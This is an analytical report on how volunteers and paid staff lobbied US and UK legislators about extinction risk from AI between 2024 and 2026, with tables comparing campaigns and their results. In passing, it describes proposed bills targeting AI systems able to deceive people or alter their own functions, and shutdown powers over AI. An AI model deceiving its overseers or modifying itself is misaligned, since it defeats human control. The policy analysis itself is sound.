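De Simone arranged meetings for at least sixty people at PauseCon, compared with the 25 volunteers at Citizens' Climate Lobby's first lobby day. PauseAI US had told applicants that they would meet all of their congressional offices, but some offices had no free slot. Volunteers dropped in on those offices anyway to leave material and get the name of a contact. There is no published total of meetings. Sixty people with three offices each would mean at most 180, and probably far fewer, because people from the same state share senators.

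The volunteers' requests depended on which office they were visiting.

| Office | Ask |
|---|---|
| Every office | Support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development, and publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction |
| Offices that wanted something more moderate | Support the AI Risk Evaluation Act |
| Members of the foreign affairs committees and the House committee on China | Hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty |
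| Members of the commerce committees | Hold a hearing on extinction risk and regulation at home |
| Members of the Senate Commerce Committee | Also press for a vote of the full Senate on the AI Risk Evaluation Act |

It makes sense to ask committee members for hearings because they can help bring them about. But Republicans controlled every committee, and a participant whose group met only Democrats' offices thought those members had little power to get a hearing. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so the same request to the same offices should be much more effective from January 2027.

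The fullest account of the meetings comes from this participant, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, but came in a private capacity. In two days the participant visited five offices:

- At the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, a constituent led the meeting, and the participant, who lives elsewhere in the state, came along.
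- Several New Jersey volunteers dropped in on Senator Cory Booker's office. Nobody was free, and they left with a contact for later.
- A group from New Jersey met a staffer for the state's other senator, Andy Kim.
- The participant went alone to the office of Representative Donald Norcross and got two staffers instead of one. The office had moved the meeting forward.
- De Simone had an appointment with Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso on behalf of a constituent who couldn't come, and the participant joined him. A vote held Escobar up, so she only looked in to say hello.

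A campaign could count these as five meetings, but only three were constituent meetings. Booker's office didn't hold one, and nobody who spoke to Escobar's office seems to have lived in El Paso, so that was probably the meeting where an office learned least about its voters. The participant still thought the conversation at Escobar's office might have been the best of the trip, because working as a pair with De Simone went so well.

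The participant acknowledged that visitors could tell little from the meetings themselves, since staffers are polite to everybody and part of their job is making visitors feel heard. Some staffers asked good questions, including how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether PauseAI US works with AI companies (it doesn't). Two New Jersey volunteers left one meeting with a possible route into at least two more offices. These are signs of interest, but PauseAI US does not seem to have published anything on what the offices did afterwards.

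On 16 April, two days after PauseCon ended, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power with AI executives and academics. Fears of destruction soon came up, according to the news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. The timing does not show that the volunteers influenced the roundtable, since the subcommittee had probably invited its guests well before the volunteers reached Washington.

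Volunteers may also have to explain which PauseAI they belong to. The international organisation has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the title of a forum discussion, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Few staffers will have followed the dispute, but one who looks up the name before a meeting could come across it.

### A coalition in Pittsburgh

Lobby days come once or twice a year but offices deal with AI all year, so PauseAI US trains local leaders to arrange constituent meetings in their own districts. In April 2026 it had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year. It has since passed 50.

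The most detailed account of district work comes from outside that network. The Pittsburgh volunteer whose advice on meetings appears earlier founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, a group of organisations, in February 2026. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, then recruitment slowed. The founder had expected to need at least fifteen members before a congressional office would listen, but found that a handful was enough. The work took two to six hours a week.

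The founder's first meeting produced some of the most useful evidence for constituent lobbying on AI. The staffer was already worried about extinction and had been urging the representative to take it more seriously, but the representative kept replying that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents. As with PauseAI's member of the European Parliament, the obstacle was the politician's belief about voters, which an expert briefing would not have changed.

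A coalition of organisations is an odd way to remove it, though. When the League of Women Voters joins, the office learns that the League's local leaders think the issue deserves attention, but not how many of its members have thought about extinction. Most members may not even know that the League has signed up. Congressional staffers in the letters experiment were already sceptical that members of a citizens' group spoke for the district. The coalition would answer the representative's question better if each organisation sent two or three people who could explain how their colleagues had come to care about AI.

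The coalition's early contact with the office helped it get a longer meeting after the Hugging Face incident, because the office already knew the founder. The founder calls the results promising but notes that they come from a single case. The representative had not yet made a public statement.

### Counting the meetings

ControlAI's US briefings have reached more offices with fewer people than any volunteer effort. lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months up to spring 2026. If the 18 members belong to those offices, ControlAI met the legislator at up to one office in five, a much higher share than CREDO's constituents did. ControlAI could choose which offices to approach and keep asking, which constituents are less able to do because each has only one representative and two senators. lgonza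 doesn't say what any of the 18 members did afterwards.

| Campaign | Period | Reported contact | Who spoke to the offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 to spring 2025 | 406 meetings | Mostly paid staff |
| PauseAI US | August to late 2024 | 16 offices | Its organiser |
| Center for AI Policy's demo day | February 2025 | 14 student teams, number of offices unknown | Students |
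| ControlAI | About nine months to spring 2026 | 18 members, staff at more than 90 offices | Paid staff |
| PauseCon | April 2026 | Meetings for at least 60 people | Volunteers, sometimes with an organiser |
| Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition | From February 2026 | A continuing relationship with one House office | Its volunteer founder |

These figures can't be added up because some count meetings, others count offices or people, and the same legislative assistant may appear in several rows. The 194 meetings with lawmakers that PauseAI US reports probably include some of the meetings in the table. The figures do show that a congressional staffer who had heard about extinction from AI by summer 2026 was more likely to have heard about it from a professional than from a constituent.

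### State capitals

State legislatures should probably suit volunteers better than Congress does. The average US House district has about 760,000 residents, compared with about 135,000 in a New York Assembly district and 109,000 in an Illinois House district, so each visitor represents a larger share of the voters. Many state legislators have only one or two aides, and a visitor is more likely to meet the legislator in person. California is the exception, which is inconvenient for volunteers because most of the leading AI companies are based there. A California state senator has a full-time staff and represents nearly a million people, more than the average US House member does.

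Most state legislatures sit for only part of the year, and a bill can go from its first hearing to a final vote in a few months. Volunteers who start organising when they read about a bill in the newspaper may be too late to influence its text, so they need to know their legislator before the session begins.

De Simone is one of the few AI campaigners who have lobbied both Congress and state legislatures. Before joining PauseAI US, he met with about 60 state legislative offices in Massachusetts and California, and he says he helped persuade both legislatures to pass environmental bills against industry opposition. That is a better record than hundreds of meetings in Congress that have produced no law, but he was describing his two most notable successes, and the bills concerned clean energy and pollinator protection, which were familiar causes with many other supporters.

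Four state bills on the safety of advanced AI have attracted national attention.

| Bill | Main provision | Outcome | Documented outside advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety precautions for the largest models | The governor vetoed it in 2024 | Organisations and open letters |
| California SB 53 | Published safety measures, protection for whistleblowers | Became law in 2025 | Encode as a formal sponsor |
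| New York RAISE Act | Published safety measures, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Became law in 2025 | Encode, and calls to the governor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits of companies' safety practices | Became law in 2026 | Encode |

No published account seems to describe volunteers meeting their own legislators about any of the four. Encode says it helped pass the last three. It was an official sponsor of SB 53 in California, where a bill's outside sponsor usually helps develop it and organises support for it. Encode employs a director of California policy in Sacramento, and its representatives stood beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed the Illinois law. All of this is professional advocacy, although Encode began as a youth movement.

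The clearest example of a citizen's involvement is a phone call to New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, at the end of its session, but Hochul didn't have to decide on it until December. The governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and supporters feared that Hochul would use this power to weaken the act until it matched California's law. One New Yorker spent about 20 hours researching the question, published a guide asking other residents to ring the governor, and rang on 9 December to leave a message. The caller admitted having no idea whether it would matter, but reasoned that a call takes only a few minutes.

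The signed law requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the deadline was one of the provisions the guide had praised. Nobody can say whether the calls had anything to do with it. The guide came out late, when callers had to persuade one governor who answers to the whole state rather than 213 legislators with small districts. A single resident's call counts for much less with a governor.

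No volunteer meetings are documented in the states with new laws. The volunteers' best-documented meetings were in Congress, which has passed no comparable law. Volunteers may still have played a part in the states, since a conversation in an assembly member's district office leaves no record unless someone writes it up, and professional groups have more reason to publish their successes. But a campaign that cites these laws as proof that constituent meetings work has no evidence for that claim.

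Volunteers also have a reason to visit congressional offices to protect state laws such as New York's RAISE Act. A coalition run by Encode helped defeat a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but members of Congress have since put forward other bills that would override state laws.

### Autumn 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had resigned after four months and given up his shares in the company to say so. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by that Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans,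 including Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session.

Members favoured very different responses. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill that would require every AI system to have an off switch controlled by people. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had introduced the bill with him, urged caution and said AI needed to flourish. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. The Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and the only related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson had scheduled was about data centres.

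Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. For 16 September he called a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A week later he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its terms, as described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), go well beyond anything volunteers had offered as a moderate option:

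- The bill bans AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity.
- It also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, alter their own functions or help to design weapons of mass destruction.
- Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules.
- That department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

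Roll Call named no sponsors other than Sanders and Casar. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, praised them for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the ban and asked for something "more measured". President Trump, who would have to sign any such law or negotiate any such agreement, had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a global "scheme to control" AI.

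A more moderate Senate bill seemed to have better prospects. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. According to people close to the talks cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. A day after Gold's article, Politico reported that the talks had reached an impasse. Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz planned to go to the Senate floor to demand passage of a different AI security bill.

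Both were still only proposals on 18 November, when *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed the AI bills before Congress for readers who work in the field. The post argues that the text of these bills can still be changed, and gives an example of why that matters. Some drafts would have the government license organisations to evaluate AI systems, and people involved in writing them had suggested conditions such as being a for-profit company or taking no money from funders with links to an AI company. These conditions could exclude METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent evaluators. A volunteer who works in AI could explain that to a staffer in ten minutes. The post suggests that other constituents instead show that the issue matters to voters.

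No public record exists of a lobby day on AI after Coxon's resignation, though September should have been a good time for one, as should November, when members were planning for the new Congress. Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference about AI legislation, and the November post came out of another conference there, but neither seems to have included organised constituent meetings. The post's author thinks staffers wanted to talk to people who work on AI safety much more than they were doing.

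### Preparation and events

Three years of visits may have taught offices what loss of control means, so that members were ready to respond when an insider, Coxon, confirmed the risk that autumn. It is also possible that members had mostly ignored the volunteers and would have reacted to Coxon in the same way without the visits.

The timing favours the second explanation. Dozens of members spoke out within three days, after years in which far fewer had. Coxon's message was much the same as the one volunteers had taken to the Capitol in April, so the difference must lie mainly in who was speaking and how many people heard. He had inside knowledge of the industry and had given up his job and shares to speak, which showed far more commitment than a day off work and a train fare. The warning was also on the news, so members could expect voters to ask them about it.

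Coxon's resignation more likely added urgency to the Klobuchar bill than prompted it. IAPP reported, citing people with knowledge of the negotiations, that the resignation was the main motive, but Gold described the bill as already in progress less than two days after Coxon's post, and senators from two parties rarely get so far so fast. They may have started work after the Hugging Face incident. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI held its first briefing, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act was a year old. The international agreements in the Sanders and Casar bill closely resemble what PauseCon's volunteers had asked for, but no account shows that volunteers had discussed the idea with either office, and by then it had many other advocates.

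Overlap between the offices a campaign visited and the members who spoke out would be weak evidence that the campaign persuaded them. Suppose "dozens" means 48 members, or 9% of Congress. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 offices, so about eight of those members would have been on its list by chance, even if the briefings had no effect. The real overlap would probably be larger, because campaigns visit sympathetic members first. ControlAI could therefore believe in good faith that it had persuaded ten members when it had persuaded none.

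If anyone did make lawmakers more receptive, volunteers did only a small part of that work. The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI account for most of the counted visits. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of Horizon, a programme that helps people with technical knowledge get policy jobs in Washington. According to the Washington Examiner, Humans First got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter in which they asked for government approval of the most powerful models before release. That letter probably gave Republican members more protection from political criticism than a visit from PauseAI US could.

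Preparation can also fail or backfire. Green-Lowe had predicted that the staffers who consulted his centre would turn to it again after a "warning shot", a frightening but not catastrophic incident, but the centre ran short of money more than a year before the warning shot came. His prediction is still plausible, and the Pittsburgh coalition's experience after Hugging Face fits it. One Democrat, the party's most senior member on a House or Senate committee, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who arrive with such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member didn't say who those people were, but earlier visitors may have made at least one office harder to win over.

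State legislators' actions give some support to both stories. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation, so legislators don't always need a shock to act. But the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, who were already committed to the issue, later asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the Hugging Face incident as their reason.

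By November, members had a third source of pressure. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined extinction, jobs and electricity bills, so members can't learn from it which of these worried their constituents. Still, the poll gave every office a measure of voter concern at the same time, which no lobby day could do. Volunteers who visit in 2027 will have less need to show that voters care about AI and more need to show which AI issues they care about.

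Events seem to explain most of the sudden attention, while earlier work, nearly all of it by professionals, probably affected which proposals members had available. PauseAI US could test how much volunteers contributed, because it already has records of which districts its sixty or more PauseCon participants came from. For each of these districts, it could pick a similar one with no participant, matching them on party, committee seats and anything the member had said about AI before April, then compare what the two members said in the week after 8 September. People who worry about AI may live in districts whose members were going to speak out anyway, so this comparison would be weaker than a randomized one. With about sixty pairs, it would also detect only a large effect.

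## Constituents and MPs at Westminster

Americans who lobby Congress usually talk to a staffer. Volunteers at Westminster are more likely to meet the politician, because an MP represents far fewer people than a member of the House of Representatives and has far fewer staff, often just two to five, according to ControlAI. But a backbench MP has less power than a member of Congress to change the law.

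### Surgeries, meetings and green cards

A surgery is a session, usually on a Friday or Saturday, when an MP sees constituents one after another in the area the MP represents. Most people want help with a personal problem, such as housing or a visa, so the slots are short. A man murdered the MP Jo Cox outside her surgery in 2016, and another murdered Sir David Amess at his in 2021. Many MPs now ask constituents to book, and give the address only afterwards. The closest equivalent in Congress is a visit to the district office, where a constituent will probably meet a caseworker rather than the member. A surgery suits a volunteer who can't travel to London, as long as they say when booking that they want to discuss policy.

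Constituents who want a longer conversation can email their MP's office and ask for a meeting at Parliament, in the constituency or by video. MPs are generally at Westminster from Monday to Thursday.

Constituents who get no reply can still go to Parliament and fill in a green card, a form for requesting that their MP come and meet them on the spot. Parliament's staff then try to find the MP. If they can't, they pass the card on, so the MP's office at least learns that someone came. In Washington, visitors can knock on a member's office door, as PauseCon's volunteers did, and someone will normally talk to them. Visitors to Westminster can't freely walk around MPs' offices, so if they use a green card and the MP doesn't come, they meet no one.

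### What a backbencher can deliver

Party whips tell MPs how to vote, and a party can suspend MPs who disobey. A suspended MP can't stand for the party at the next election unless readmitted. American party leaders have weaker threats, because voters choose most candidates for Congress in primaries. Well over a hundred MPs in the governing party are also ministers or ministers' aides, who have to support the government's position or resign. Members of Congress don't face this constraint, because they can't serve in the president's cabinet at the same time.

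The government also controls most of the Commons' time. Its business comes first at most sittings, and bills from individual MPs get only 13 Fridays in a normal session. Leaders of the majority party control the agenda in the US House too, but they don't run the executive branch, and the president's own party sometimes refuses to pass what the president wants.

Backbenchers have several ways to put pressure on ministers without voting against their party.

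| What an MP can do | What the government has to do | Closest equivalent in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a minister a question | Answer it | Questions to officials at committee hearings |
| Write to a minister | Reply, by custom | Letters to federal agencies |
| Get a debate | Send a minister to respond | Floor speeches, which no official has to answer |
| Propose an amendment to a government bill | Respond to it if MPs debate it | Amendments in committee, or on the floor if the rules allow |
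| Introduce a bill | Nothing | Introducing a bill, or cosponsoring one |
| Make a public statement | Nothing | The same |

In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a service that republishes debates, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough to deal with existential risks from AI. The minister replied that regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, and that a new law allowed the government to bring more chatbots under regulation. The minister didn't address loss of control, but the reply gave volunteers an official position to challenge at their next meeting.

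Letters can show that several MPs share a concern. TheyWorkForYou (2026), a site that tracks what MPs do, has the text of an open letter from early 2026 asking for strong AI regulation. The letter's signatories include the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. Sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok prompted the letter, rather than the risk of extinction.

Debates put more of the government's reasoning on record. Many take place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister speaks last and MPs can't vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Debates in the main chamber are more prominent. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had secured one for 19 November 2026. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international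 cooperation.

A backbencher's bill has much worse prospects. Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill against superintelligence on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP propose a law in a short speech. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. It probably never happened, since Davies described Lake's debate the following week as the chamber's first on regulating advanced AI. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. A volunteer who asks an MP to support one should therefore think of it as asking for a public statement.

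Parliament's committees can also force the government to respond. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the deadline for answering a human rights committee's 20 recommendations, which include new duties for AI developers. A US congressional committee can summon officials and demand documents, but the president has no comparable duty to answer its recommendations. A constituent whose MP sits on a relevant committee could therefore ask the MP to seek a recommendation instead of a law.

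### The liability lobby day

PauseAI UK invited its volunteers to Parliament on 23 June 2026 to ask for a law making AI developers liable for severe harm. On its event page, the group told them to email their MP beforehand, using a tool that found the MP and drafted the message. Anyone without an appointment could fill in a green card. Meetings and green card requests ran from 1pm to 4pm, followed by a trip to the pub. Volunteers didn't need to register with Parliament or stay for the whole event.

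The event page listed 12 people as going. PauseAI UK doesn't seem to have published how many came, how many MPs they met or how many of those MPs supported the campaign. Each volunteer has only one MP, so 12 people could hold constituent meetings with at most 12 of the 650 MPs. Twelve Americans from different states could have visited the offices of up to 36 of their own senators and representatives.

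The best first-hand account is the Oxford volunteer's story of meeting an MP, which describes the same campaign and probably the same day. PauseAI UK gave the volunteer a draft email, a policy briefing, directions to the right entrance and an idea of how such conversations go. The MP agreed that AI needed guard rails, but often worried about different things than the volunteer did. The MP offered to follow up, and later signed the campaign's open letter to the Prime Minister.

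This is a good result for an afternoon's work by three people, but it comes from one meeting with an apparently sympathetic MP. Signing also didn't require the MP to vote against their party. The volunteer found it hard to say how valuable the meeting was.

Some of the campaign's material could have caused trouble in a less friendly meeting. According to the event page, one person used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the personal data of 195 million citizens, but Mexico has only about 130 million people. The number may refer to records rather than people, in which case a volunteer who repeated the page's wording would still have made an obvious mistake.

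An MP could also object that existing law covers much of this harm. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that businesses and professionals could already be liable under English private law in a range of circumstances. Many of the examples concern people who use AI at work. Volunteers would need to explain why the company that built a model should also be liable when a stranger misuses it.

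In November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "liability and redress" among ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards. This may help PauseAI UK get more meetings, though there is no evidence that its lobby day influenced the committee.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK got a clearer result in August 2025, when it asked members to email their MPs about an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty-three parliamentarians from at least ten parties signed. The letter (PauseAI UK, 2025) accused the company of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information that PauseAI UK thought it had promised.

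A letter like this avoids most of the problems with the whip. It criticised a company, so MPs in the governing party could sign without opposing a minister. It also made a narrow request that they could support without accepting that AI might cause extinction.

After the letter, Google DeepMind confirmed to TIME magazine that it had given the government's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it. A few months later, the institute got access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. The letter may have encouraged the earlier access, but the company could have had other reasons.

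It is also unclear how many of the 63 signed because a constituent emailed them. Some were peers, who have no constituents. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also lists several of the signatories as supporters, including Lake and the former Defence Secretary Lord Browne. ControlAI's staff had met more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, so some signatories may have been receptive before PauseAI UK's members wrote.

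The letter helped PauseAI UK build relationships. Several signatories spoke on 10 December 2025 in a Westminster Hall debate that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, believes three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches. Mohamed later asked for the group's help with an oral question and proposed one of its amendments to the government's cyber security bill.

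This was probably amendment 6 in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have required officials to send the AI Security Institute technical information about certain cyber incidents involving AI within 72 hours. This is a more advanced request than signing a letter, and it came from a relationship with one MP. But organisers wrote the notes and amendments. Constituents' emails may have helped to start the relationship, while PauseAI UK's policy work kept it going.

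Miller estimated in 2026 that about 100 people would fairly reliably come to a PauseAI UK event or do something when the group asked, so they could cover at most about 100 constituencies. The group had reported that a film screening in Parliament helped to inform MPs and peers. When someone asked how many had attended, Miller said two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers. These figures are more useful than the original description, and PauseAI UK could publish similar ones for its lobby day.

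### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has kept much better records, but its paid staff did the briefing. lgonza reports that about three of its nine to fifteen employees worked directly on UK parliamentary outreach. By 5 May 2026, they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed a statement about superintelligence. Ninety-three of the signatories were at Westminster, split almost evenly between MPs and peers, so about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

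About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The rate excludes those who signed by email, or in person before their meeting started. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would produce only 78 signatures, so at least 40 or so of the 125 must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Politicians who agree to a briefing are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate doesn't show what would happen if ControlAI could meet everyone.

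Constituents seem to have contributed a small share of the signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate could be too low, because if an MP received emails, then agreed to a briefing and signed, ControlAI would probably credit the briefing. It could also be too high, because some of those MPs might have signed anyway. ControlAI now invites supporters to join local "Citizens Chapters", which could eventually show whether its volunteers do better in person.

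Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign. Lord Fairfax secured the first, held on 8 January 2026. In it, a peer asked the government to protect humanity from extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. One compared the situation to IVF, where a British committee had proposed a limit on embryo research before scientists could reach it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debates gave the subject a serious hearing, but they provide little evidence about pressure from voters because peers don't face elections.

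ControlAI's most ambitious result in the Commons was NC12, an amendment that Sobel proposed in March with ControlAI's advice. The amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, could give ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened catastrophic harm. They would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

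The eleven other sponsors of NC12 were Lake, Mohamed, two Conservatives and seven Labour MPs. Labour had suspended three of the seven, John McDonnell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman, in 2024 or 2025 after they defied the leadership on other issues. It later took them back. MPs with that history may be easier to recruit for an amendment the government hasn't accepted, but their support isn't evidence that more loyal colleagues would follow.

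MPs discussed NC12 on 16 June, along with nearly twenty other proposed new clauses. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, supported it in a speech that also covered her constituents' objections to a data centre near their village, according to Hansard. An MP can in this way connect a local complaint to a much larger danger. Another MP said of a different proposal, "I will not be pushing it to a vote", and asked the minister to consider it instead. Backbenchers often settle for this because a minister's promise to look again may achieve more than a vote they are certain to lose.

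In November, *Guardrails for growth* still listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, so NC12 doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Chris Bloore, one of NC12's sponsors, sits on the committee that wrote the report. The idea may have reached the report through him, though the committee had many other sources of evidence.

ControlAI has reported no clear increase in signatories since May. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, and Sobel both put the July total at more than 125. Recruitment may have slowed, or ControlAI may have stopped updating the number while it worked on the bill.

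ControlAI did persuade politicians to support stronger measures. On 11 September, it published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill wasn't the right approach. The letter appeared three days after Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction began to alarm politicians in Washington, so that news may also have helped ControlAI.

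### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. For each campaign, they recorded how many people signed, how long it took and how many staff worked on it, then rated how demanding the request was and how new the issue was. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found.

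Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community and disclosed its close ties to ControlAI, which supplied some of the data and could comment on the draft. The authors made the ratings themselves. Their recommendation that donors give ControlAI more money goes well beyond what a count of signatures can support.

The choice of campaigns also weakens the comparison. One recruited local councillors and another collected pledges from voters, so neither shows how quickly politicians in Parliament sign up. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while some other totals include only MPs, and counting MPs alone gives a very different result.

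| Campaign | Main method | What MPs did | MPs | Period | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Briefings by paid staff | Signed a general statement | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Pressure from constituents | Backed a particular climate bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Public pressure and local referendums | Supported a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
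| The Big Ask | Letters from constituents, with a coalition of charities | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its rate is even lower if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says ControlAI began asking parliamentarians for support. But this measure disadvantages long campaigns, because they usually recruit the most sympathetic MPs first. A fairer test would compare every campaign's first sixteen months.

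ControlAI also campaigned on a less familiar issue. Zero Hour began after Parliament had set a net zero emissions target, and the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and a wealthy, well-connected chairman. When ControlAI started, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement about extinction from AI, according to lgonza. ControlAI's total of 46 MPs is therefore more impressive than the monthly rate suggests.

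The signatures don't all mean the same thing. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which MPs use to record an opinion and almost never debate. Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill. ControlAI's statement mentions extinction, which could embarrass a cautious MP, but its signatories ask the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding AI regulation. Labour promised this in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign while supporting party policy. The study rates both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as high in difficulty, but MPs may have seen ControlAI's differently.

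A better comparison would be what signatories did next. Only 12 MPs, including Sobel, signed NC12. Even if all 12 had also signed ControlAI's statement, they would be about a quarter of its supporters in the Commons. Comparable figures for the other campaigns would show whose signatories were most willing to do further work.

### Constituents or paid staff

The closest available comparison of constituent pressure with staff briefings is between the climate campaign Zero Hour and ControlAI. Zero Hour has more than 75,000 registered supporters and one or two people working on Parliament, while ControlAI has three people doing that work. Zero Hour recruited between 1.5 and 2.9 MPs per month for each person, and ControlAI recruited about one. These rates leave out the many unpaid hours of Zero Hour's volunteers, and climate change was an easier subject to introduce. Still, the comparison is a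 reason to think that organised constituents could make an AI campaign's small staff more effective.

The Big Ask shows what constituents can help achieve on a much larger scale. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in 2005 to demand a law committing Britain to cutting emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, an average of roughly 310 letters per MP, compared with about 15 per MP for ControlAI's 10,000 emails. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and the bill became law in 2008.

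Constituents were one reason among several. More than 100 organisations joined the coalition, Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff, and David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, supported the demand. Parties were competing to look green, so ministers had little to lose by agreeing. Letters probably helped make the bill attractive to party leaders, which is different from persuading MPs to defy those leaders.

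RESULTS UK, a sister of the American anti-poverty group, trains citizens to lobby, and its 23 staff also organise events and run all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. More than 375 parliamentarians belong to the groups it supports. Membership is a much weaker commitment than backing a bill, and RESULTS UK has been working since 1986, so the total can't show whether its volunteers or its staff matter more. Its staff do give volunteers a regular place to send an interested MP after a meeting, which PauseAI UK's lobby day lacked.

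### When the party line is fixed

No published field experiment seems to have tested whether hearing from constituents changes how British MPs vote when whipped. The People's Vote experiment described earlier increased emails to MPs about Brexit, but couldn't measure whether the emails affected votes. The Belgian experiment with televised protests involved politicians in another system with strong parties, but measured only what they said they might do. The American experiments on calls and emails are a poor guide to British votes in which defying the whip could end an MP's career.

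In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whip to support a referendum on membership of the European Union. lgonza cites a poll from before the People's Pledge began in which 61% of the public wanted one. Most of the public therefore agreed with the rebels, but many of the rebels had opposed the EU for years, and the newspapers supported them too. The motion lost by 483 votes to 111, but in 2013 Cameron, the Prime Minister, promised a referendum, so the rebellion may have mattered more as a warning to the leadership than as a vote.

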